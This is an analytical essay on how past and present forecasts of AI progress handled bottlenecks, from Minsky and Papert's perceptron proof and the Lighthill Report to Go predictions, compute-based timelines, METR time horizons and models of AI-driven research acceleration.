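In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a kind of neural network called a perceptron could not do certain tasks. A perceptron, as they defined it, adds up weighted evidence from many detectors and answers yes if the total passes a threshold. They showed that if each detector sees only a small part of an image, no choice of weights lets a perceptron tell whether a figure is all in one piece.

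Their proof uses a long figure in two pieces. Changing the shape of either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two pieces. No detector is large enough to cover both ends.

1. The original figure is in two pieces, so its total must be below the threshold, say by 1.
2. Changing the left end joins the pieces, so the detectors there must add more than 1 to the total, say 2.
3. Changing the right end instead also joins them, so the detectors there must add more than 1 as well, say 2.
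4. Changing both ends adds 4, which puts the total 3 above the threshold. The perceptron answers that the figure is in one piece, which is wrong.

Adding more detectors of the same size would not help, and neither would longer training. Minsky and Papert wrote that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with such machines, with generally disappointing results on harder problems. They added that the situation "isn't usually improved much by increasing the size and running time". They were describing a stall, but they gave no measurements.

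Minsky and Papert did not estimate how long the obstacle would last. The remedy was to add layers of units between the detectors and the output and find a way to train them. Their book, as quoted on Quotewise, a site that collects quotations, gives their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". But they considered confirming or rejecting this judgment an important research problem, and thought somebody might discover "some powerful convergence theorem". Instead, the layers were trained with backpropagation, which became popular 17 years after the book and worked in practice without a guarantee that it would find the best weights.

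*One AI or Many?* (Papert, 1988) described a newer network that needed 2,232 repetitions to learn to tell whether two inputs, each zero or one, were different. The task has the same structure as the proof, because the answer is yes only if exactly one of two things has changed. Papert admitted that the book had been "misleading" in suggesting that single-layer networks were the heart of the field, but still thought people were exaggerating the power of the newer networks. The slump of the 1990s made that view look reasonable until 2012.

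### Lighthill and Feigenbaum

In 1972 the mathematician James Lighthill spent two months studying AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which wanted an outsider's view. His survey appeared with comments by other scientists in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He blamed many of the field's disappointments on the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts or steps a program has to combine. In theorem proving, he wrote, this explosion was "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

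He was right about methods such as blind backtracking, which gain little from faster computers. But clause learning and other methods later avoided much of the unnecessary work, so the explosion was less of a barrier than he thought.

Unlike most critics, Lighthill gave a date. He thought it unrealistic to expect anyone to build a general system in the twentieth century that could learn and effectively use a large body of knowledge. He was right, and his forecast was much better than some he received. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that machines might have all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and exceed human intelligence by 2000.

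Lighthill's judgements of particular tasks were worse. He wrote that recognising handwritten characters appeared "completely out of reach", and that programs could learn to recognise words from many speakers only if the vocabulary was tiny, such as the ten digits. LeCun's network, trained on examples, was reading handwritten postal codes by 1989, and Sphinx II, trained on recordings of many speakers, was recognising far more than ten words by 1992.

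Lighthill also noticed that programs succeeded when people gave them detailed knowledge of a narrow problem. One of his examples was a program that worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. This approach worked for a while, but a shortage of such knowledge then limited it. Edward Feigenbaum, who had helped create the chemistry program, later called acquiring this knowledge the critical bottleneck in building expert systems.

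Feigenbaum was describing a difficulty his field already had, and he did not predict how long it would last. He identified the obstacle correctly and came closer than most to the remedy, because his group at Stanford also worked on programs that derived chemical rules from data. But such programs could not yet supply the broad knowledge that expert systems lacked.

Lighthill's survey may also have prolonged the problems it described. An overview published with the online edition reports that the survey caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders, which lasted almost a decade. If this led to less research, it would have helped the survey's pessimistic forecast come true. The effect was probably small, since most AI research took place outside Britain.

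### Forecasts from hardware

Hans Moravec took the opposite approach and treated compute as the main obstacle. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalled how his forecasts of human-level robots had changed:

| When he made it | Operations per second needed | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | About 1984, with an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | About 20 years later, with spending like that of the weapons laboratories |
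| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | 2020 or 2030, on a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | About 2030, on a $1,000 computer |

The first two forecasts remain untested because nobody made the efforts they required. The hardware forecast has done well. By the early 2020s, graphics cards costing $1,000 to $2,000 could perform close to 100 trillion simple operations per second, although these are not equivalent to the general instructions Moravec had in mind.

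Moravec's forecast did not account for the computing needed for training. A computer that performs 100 trillion operations per second would need about a century to train GPT-3. Moravec had estimated the speed needed to run a mind like a human one and expected researchers to work out the programs as their machines improved. Companies reached today's abilities by using far more compute for training than a personal computer could provide, and by using text that did not exist in digital form when he began.

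Forecasts about Go are easier to check because a single match can settle them. In The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), David Fotland, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, said brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". The astrophysicist Piet Hut said it might take a hundred years or longer for a computer to beat humans, but it took 19 years.

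Fotland was right about the search methods then in use, as the stall of the early 2000s showed. He wanted programs to play "smart like a person", and his own recognised about 1,100 patterns and considered only five or ten of the roughly 200 possible moves. He was also right to concentrate on a few promising moves, as AlphaGo later did, but he tried to write the ability to recognise them by hand, whereas AlphaGo learned it.

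In 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu predicted in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* that brute force would produce a world-champion Go machine within ten years. With better pruning, he argued, each additional ply (one player's turn) would multiply the number of positions by only about the fourth root of the number of legal moves. Looking 12 plies ahead with 200 legal moves at each turn would then require evaluating about 200³, or 8 million, final positions.

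Hsu knew scoring those positions was the harder problem. To decide whether one group of stones would live, a program might have to search up to a million further positions, and a board could have ten groups that affected one another. He hoped a program could store and reuse the result of each local fight, so that searching a million positions would be enough to score the whole board. By those figures, choosing one move would require searching 8 trillion positions, which would take eight seconds at a trillion per second. Hsu's gut feeling was that this speed would be enough, and he calculated that custom chips could reach 100 trillion positions per second by about 2017.

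AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, nine years after Hsu's article. A neural network estimated who was winning, so AlphaGo did not need to search every local fight to the end. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Hsu was right about the date and the obstacle but wrong about how it would be overcome. The other half of AlphaGo's method, tree search with random games, had appeared in 2006, the year before Hsu's article.

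### How the forecasts compare

| Forecast or warning | Obstacle | Time expected | Actual time | Expected remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon on chess, 1957 | None | 10 years | 40 years | Better rules of thumb |
| Bar-Hillel on translation, 1960–62 | Right | "Foreseeable future", later never | About 60 years | None; called learning premature |
| Dreyfus on everyday judgement, 1965 | Right | As long as computers are digital | About 60 years | Non-digital machines |
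| Minsky and Papert on single-layer networks, 1969 | Right | None given | 17 years | Doubted more layers would help |
| Lighthill on general learning systems, 1973 | Partly right | Beyond 2000 | Beyond 2000 | Hand-written knowledge |
| Feigenbaum on expert systems, around 1980 | Right | None given | About 40 years | Partly right |
| Fotland on Go, 1997 | Right | None given | 19 years | Hand-written knowledge |
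| Hut on Go, 1997 | None | 100 years or more | 19 years | None |
| Hsu on Go, 2007 | Right | 10 years | 9 years | Much faster search |

Past forecasts only partly support the idea that critics usually name the right obstacle but overestimate how long it will last. Bar-Hillel's "never", Dreyfus's boundary and Hut's hundred years all fit this pattern. But Hut was the only critic to name a number of years, and he was an astrophysicist who liked Go, not an AI researcher. Lighthill's dated forecast proved correct, as did Bar-Hillel's first, vaguer one. Lighthill's correspondents and Simon, by contrast, expected progress far too soon.

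There is better evidence that people can see an obstacle without seeing what will remove it. In translation, handwriting recognition and Go, the solution was a program that learned what people had been unable to state as rules. Bar-Hillel, Minsky and Papert, and Lighthill all considered some form of learning and doubted it would work. Their doubts were reasonable, since the learning programs they knew performed poorly. But learning programs in 1970 also had very little compute and data, a shortage that later ended.

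This also makes it hard to predict how long an obstacle will last, because that depends on when somebody finds a remedy. Hsu named the wrong remedy but still got the date right, perhaps by luck. His forecast may also have been helped by the fact that AlphaGo, like the machine he had planned, depended on faster hardware, so a forecast based on hardware could be about right whichever method won. One correct forecast is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

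The record is biased in two ways. First, we can measure how long an obstacle lasted only after it has been overcome, so a critic who predicts that it will last forever can be proved wrong but not right. Second, people mostly remember warnings that later seemed important. They have little reason to quote a specialist who worried about an obstacle that vanished a year later, so counting famous warnings makes critics look better at identifying obstacles than they were.

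A warning's reputation can also change. Mikel Olazaran argues in *Social Studies of Science* that the early official view of the perceptron debate, that researchers had to abandon neural networks, owed much to the rise of rival approaches to AI. People rewrote that history after neural networks revived in the late 1980s. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark about sterility in *Perceptrons* "the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology", although the proof in *Perceptrons* is still correct.

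## Do current forecasts allow for missing inputs?

Hsu's forecast about Go relied on an estimate of how many positions a machine would have to search. Many current AI forecasts similarly estimate how much compute developers will have and convert it into a level of capability. A missing input makes that conversion unreliable, so it matters whether a forecasting model can account for one.

### Biological anchors

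In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published a draft forecast that refined Moravec's comparison of computers with brains. Cotra asked how much compute it would take to train an AI system that could transform the economy, and when somebody could afford it.

1. A human brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. Training might therefore take anything from 10²⁴ operations, a brain's total over about 30 years, to 10⁴¹, a rough total for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. Cotra gave most weight to estimates in between, which she based on neural networks.
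3. Each year compute gets cheaper, developers can spend more, and better algorithms reduce the amount needed.
4. The chance that somebody can afford the training by a given year is the forecast. It reached 50% at around 2050.

In this calculation, better algorithms only reduce the compute needed, at a steady rate. Cotra assigned a 10% probability to training needing more compute than any of her estimates, and that 10% could include cases where an idea is missing. But more compute cannot replace some ideas. For example, no number of extra random games would have given the Go programs of 2005 the improvement they got from tree search a year later.

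Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in 2021 that brains and programs use computation so differently that we can't use the brain's total to estimate how much an undiscovered algorithm would need. In 2022, Cotra moved her median date earlier, to about 2040. Forecasters now rely more on measured trends.

### Extrapolating time horizons

The best-known trend comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This length, called the time horizon, doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

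The choice of doubling time matters a lot. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that take a month of work, or about 167 hours, requires 7.4 doublings. That takes 4.3 years at 210 days per doubling and 2.7 years at 135 days.

Such an extrapolation uses only dates and scores, so it doesn't account for compute, data or ideas separately. But the past trend already reflects the new data and ideas that complemented compute along the way. For example, developers began training models to reason in 2024, and the horizon then grew faster. Extending the trend assumes that developers will keep finding similarly valuable ideas at a similar rate. If they stopped finding them, the forecaster would learn this only when the trend slowed.

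### What if compute grows more slowly?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to work out what drives the trend. In their model, time horizon depends on training compute and on how efficiently algorithms use it:

growth of time horizon = e × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

They estimated e at about 0.45. With unchanged algorithms, ten times the training compute would then make the time horizon 2.8 times as long.

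They also assumed that algorithms improve only because developers run experiments, and that the compute for those experiments is the only input that counts. Since ideas may get harder to find, a fixed amount of experimental compute brings slower and slower progress, and steady progress requires ever more compute. If training compute and experimental compute grow in step, the formula simplifies to

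growth of time horizon = constant × growth of compute

so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon.

The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth continues at about its past rate until around 2028 and then slows. With that slowdown, AI agents would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend implies. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years.

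A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows. If growth halves at the start of 2028, a milestone then one year away takes two years, a delay of one year, and a milestone then four years away takes eight, a delay of four.

As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute in a nearly straight line over about four orders of magnitude, but levelled off at the highest levels of compute. All the Llama models were trained on the same collection of text, so the biggest had too little text for their size. Correcting for this with the Chinchilla formula made the line straighter, so a shortage of data explained part of the apparent weakening in compute's effect.

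Some of the bend remained. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the returns to keep falling, the forecast delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability grew from two years to seven. They do not consider the evidence from two model families decisive. Their framework also implies that algorithms became 3.5 times as efficient each year, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.9 to 37 times.

Assuming that researchers' labour does not matter distorts the forecast less than it seems, as long as the researchers are human. In a version of the model that gave labour about two thirds of the weight in research, halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, because OpenAI's staff had been growing by only 60% a year, which added little to the overall speed. AI systems that did research themselves could multiply much faster. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their model excludes this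 possibility by assumption.

The model also leaves out the possibility that a necessary idea is missing. It assumes that new algorithms arrive as soon as developers run enough experiments, so it can represent a shortage of chips but not a shortage of anything that more chips cannot supply. In Go, the ratio between progress and computing power changed abruptly in 2006, and a formula that holds this ratio constant cannot predict such a change in either direction.

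### When AI improves AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, tries to include the work of AI researchers as an input to its forecasts. Its model from the end of 2025 extends the trend in METR's time horizons until AI can do all the coding at an AI company. After that, automated coding and better "research taste", the ability to choose worthwhile experiments, speed up the search for better algorithms. Coding labour can only partly replace the compute for experiments, so progress in the model can slow if experiments need too much compute or if AI systems have poor taste. An ability that nobody thought to include can affect the forecast only through the wide ranges the forecasters put on their estimates.

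Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked when such a process could keep accelerating without any growth in human staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their argument follows one trip around the loop:

1. Better algorithms have the same effect on capability as more training compute. When algorithms become 2.7 times as efficient, a model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points.
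2. A more capable model helps researchers, so each point raises research effort by some percentage.
3. More research effort produces better algorithms. In past data both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume a one-for-one return.

Progress accelerates by itself if each gain in efficiency leads to a larger one. With these numbers, this happens only if each ECI point raises research effort by at least 15%.

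The actual gain per point seems to have been lower than 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Even if AI gave them no help at the start, a fourfold gain over 16 points is only 9% per point. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is too high, but they expect the gain per point to be rising.

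The threshold is uncertain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate for pretraining. Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate, by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, of tenfold progress a year across all stages of training. If research effort only tripled, the return to research would double and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But research effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again. The conclusion that progress is not yet accelerating by itself therefore depends on numbers that nobody outside the companies can measure well.

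Three kinds of bottleneck could weaken the loop. One is human labour, if AI can do only some parts of research. Choosing what to try next is often suggested as a part that AI can't do. But in an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models.

Compute is another input to AI research, used to run experiments and automated AI researchers and to train the resulting models. Epoch AI estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If some improvements help only in large models, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer, testing them may require ever larger experiments.

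Data is the most disputed of the three. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. If so, even clever AI programmers would soon need better data, which programming does not provide. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues argued in 2024 that better algorithms mostly let models learn more from the same data, which would ease the shortage. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI systems might help build the training tasks used in reinforcement learning.

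The loop may also speed up for a while and then stall. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that one a hundred times as efficient cuts the total from 2 units to 1.01, so overall efficiency less than doubles. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can easily check the result, as in making a program run faster. They consider it plausible that AI progress will speed up on such tasks before it does on tasks that matter more to the wider economy.

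This approach has an advantage over the time-horizon models. The gain per ECI point measures the response of research as a whole, so anything that held research back would reduce it, including a bottleneck that nobody had identified. Regular measurements could therefore give some warning, but they could not show what was missing or how the gain would change at higher capability.

### Can researchers replace compute?

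The economics of this loop depends on how far extra labour can make up for a lack of experimental compute. The production function with two equally weighted inputs shows what is at stake. In the table, compute stays fixed, output starts at 1, and ρ sets how easily researchers can replace compute:

| ρ | Twice the researchers | 100 times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (poor replacement) | 1.33 | 2.0 |
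| −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 10 |
| 1 (perfect replacement) | 1.50 | 50.5 |

Whitfill and Wu used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether compute and research labour are substitutes or complements. Researchers have become more expensive relative to compute, so Whitfill and Wu could check how strongly the companies shifted towards compute in response. When they counted all research compute, the two inputs looked like substitutes. They then counted how many experiments on models close to the largest size could be run with that compute. Those experiments need more compute as models grow, and the two inputs looked like complements under this measure.

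Those who expect a compute bottleneck argue that an idea has to work in big models, so researchers must keep running bigger tests and waiting for the results. Tom Davidson of Forethought replies that a large, fast workforce could get around this by designing more informative experiments, abandoning bad ones early and learning more from small models. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute each experiment needs. He doubts that estimates of ρ from other industries, where machines and workers have fixed roles, apply to such a workforce.

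*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, gives both sides some support. Economists have estimated that it takes 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep computer chips improving at their usual pace. A company with AI researchers could increase their number about 18-fold within hours by moving chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new ones. But Genewein and colleagues note that this speeds up only the thinking, because the AI researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for them to finish.

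Past spending is unlikely to settle the question, since no company has ever had a hundred times more researchers with the same compute. Cunningham and colleagues would prefer an experiment in which companies gave teams random amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper option, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would probably not help much. In the table, doubling the number of researchers gives an output between 1.33 and 1.50 whatever the value of ρ, and managers could hardly guess that precisely. The value of ρ makes a big difference only for large increases, which managers have never experienced.

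### Inputs that can be counted

Forecasters can count chips, power stations and text before anyone runs short of them. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI used such counts to estimate the largest training run that would be possible by 2030:

| Limit | Largest training run (operations) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
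| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency limits the size of a training run because training consists of many steps in sequence, and each takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Given all four limits, Sevilla and colleagues thought a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible, roughly 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4. Electricity and chips were the tightest limits.

These estimates cover whether compute can keep growing, not whether a model trained with 10,000 times as much compute would be much more capable. The data row is also less reliable than the electricity row, because the amount of usable text depends on how well researchers can filter and reuse it, while a power station's output is the same whoever uses it. An earlier forecast that good text would run out by 2024 failed for this reason.

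Genewein and colleagues extrapolate from a similar count. Each year, chip performance per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, spending on chips 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplied together, these give a little over elevenfold annual growth in "effective compute", which they round down to ten. At that rate, effective compute would grow 100,000-fold in five years. Unlike chips, which companies can already order for 2028, future algorithmic gains depend on ideas that nobody has had yet.

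Their list of possible obstacles includes both kinds. A shortage of electricity or money can be measured and priced. They also consider that large neural networks may not be enough, or that systems trained on human writing may be unable to form truly new concepts. No one can count the concepts such a system would lack. As an example, they suggest that a model trained on just as much text, but only on science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity.

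For this reason, Genewein and colleagues think forecasters can fit a model to past data for only one of their four routes to more capable AI, continued scaling. They consider it "near impossible" to predict true changes of paradigm, such as entirely new architectures or training methods, but still recommend using several forecasting models and updating them often. That is sensible, but models fitted to the same period will all fail to predict a change that has no precedent in that period.

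Researchers can sometimes define a suspected shortage precisely enough to measure it. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) argues that AI agents lack reliable feedback from the real world, such as confirmation that a payment cleared or a delivery arrived. If each step of a six-step purchase succeeds 90% of the time, the whole purchase succeeds only 53% of the time. The paper proposes an index of how dependable an environment is and experiments that could disprove its argument. Ding and Wang both work for Alibaba, which runs the kind of online marketplace they recommend as a source of feedback, and the shortage remains a conjecture until someone runs the experiments. But the proposal is testable, because others can measure the supposed missing input, add more of it and see whether agents improve.

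Forecasters may not know how much of an input is needed, even when it is easy to count. In 2017 researchers could have counted hours of human demonstrations for web agents, but they could not have told from the 17 hours they had that 6,300 would work much better.

### What would these methods have said about Go in 2005?

Suppose a forecaster at the end of 2005 had today's methods but only the data available then, and had to estimate when a program would beat the best Go players. The correct answer was 2016, and the decisive improvement in search algorithms was only a year away.

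Handtalk had played at about 6 kyu in 1997, and Go programs had not clearly improved since, so an extrapolation of playing strength would have extended a nearly flat line. Even at an optimistic one grade every three years, programs would have taken until the late 2040s to gain the 14 grades from there to 9 dan.

The compute-slowdown model would have given a more pessimistic forecast. It multiplies future compute growth by the ratio of past progress to past compute growth. In Go that ratio was close to zero, so the model would not have predicted a champion program from any plausible increase in processor speed.

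Applied to Go, Cotra's approach estimates the amount of compute surprisingly well but the date badly. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations per second does about 6 × 10²³ over 20 years of study. AlphaGo Zero's training in 2017 came within about a factor of four of that, although the version that beat Lee Sedol had needed far less. To get a date, a forecaster in 2005 would have had to project the size of training runs. AlexNet used about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in 2012. Starting from that level in 2005, which is generous, and doubling every 21.3 months, as training compute did before 2010, gives about 2041. The forecaster would have missed how much companies were about to spend, and could not have learned from the calculation that programs needed a different kind of search.

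An analyst counting resources in the style of Epoch AI would have found no obstacle. Electricity was plentiful, processors were improving, and there were many records of professional games, but none of this helped the programs of 2005.

Asking specialists what was missing would have worked better. They knew that programs could not score positions, and would have put that problem at the top of a list of bottlenecks like the one in *From AGI to ASI*. But most would probably have expected better hand-written knowledge or faster search to solve it, and the list would not have shown when a solution would arrive. Measuring how much extra compute helped, as Cunningham and colleagues propose for AI research, would also have shown that something was missing. In 2006 Yoshimoto and colleagues measured this for random games and correctly advised programmers to work on algorithms.

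So the quantitative methods would have been wrong in the same direction, by about 25 years or more. Forecasters using them would have either treated the stall as permanent or missed the growth in spending, while those counting resources would have missed the stall altogether. This is one case, chosen because it contains a stall. In chess, extra speed reliably improved play, so a forecaster who extended the trend in ratings would have done well.

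### Forecasts that were too slow

Recent experience resembles chess more than Go. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting political events) had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

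| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics problems) | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming contests) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

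The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027, partly because he suspected that solving hard problems with known answers was very different from having new insights. He was guessing that AI lacked an ability, and the guess looks wrong, since by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

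Forecasts of fast progress were the most accurate. According to Todd, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, a scenario many readers had considered extreme. It even underestimated revenue, projecting $38 billion a year for the leading company in September 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was about $65 billion a year.

The evidence that forecasters can stop worrying about unseen bottlenecks is weaker than the number of wrong forecasts suggests. The forecasts cover the same 18 months, and one burst of progress could make all of them too low, so they are closer to one observation than to many. Most of the tests involve mathematics or programming, where a computer can often check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment.

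The 18-month period is also short compared with past stalls. If a stall had a 5% chance of beginning each year, the chance of seeing none in 18 months would be 93%, but the chance of at least one in ten years would be 40%. If the yearly chance were 50%, the chance of seeing none in 18 months would be only 35%. Todd's results are therefore evidence against the view that a stall was imminent, but they would be almost as likely with a small yearly risk as with none.

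In early 2025, Todd did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so he often forecast a number halfway between. He traces many of his errors to this habit. Progress stayed on the faster trend, so his numbers were too low, but they would have been too high if it had fallen back. Someone who suspects a hidden bottleneck can make the same mistake by cutting every forecast a little. Go programs barely improved for several years and then improved a great deal, and a slightly slower version of the trend would have described neither period.

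It is better to use the current trend as the main case and give a separate probability to a stall, with a wide range for how long it might last. A 5% yearly risk of a stall barely changes a forecast of next year's benchmark scores. Over ten years, it adds a substantial chance that a capability will arrive much later than the trend suggests, though the median date may hardly change.
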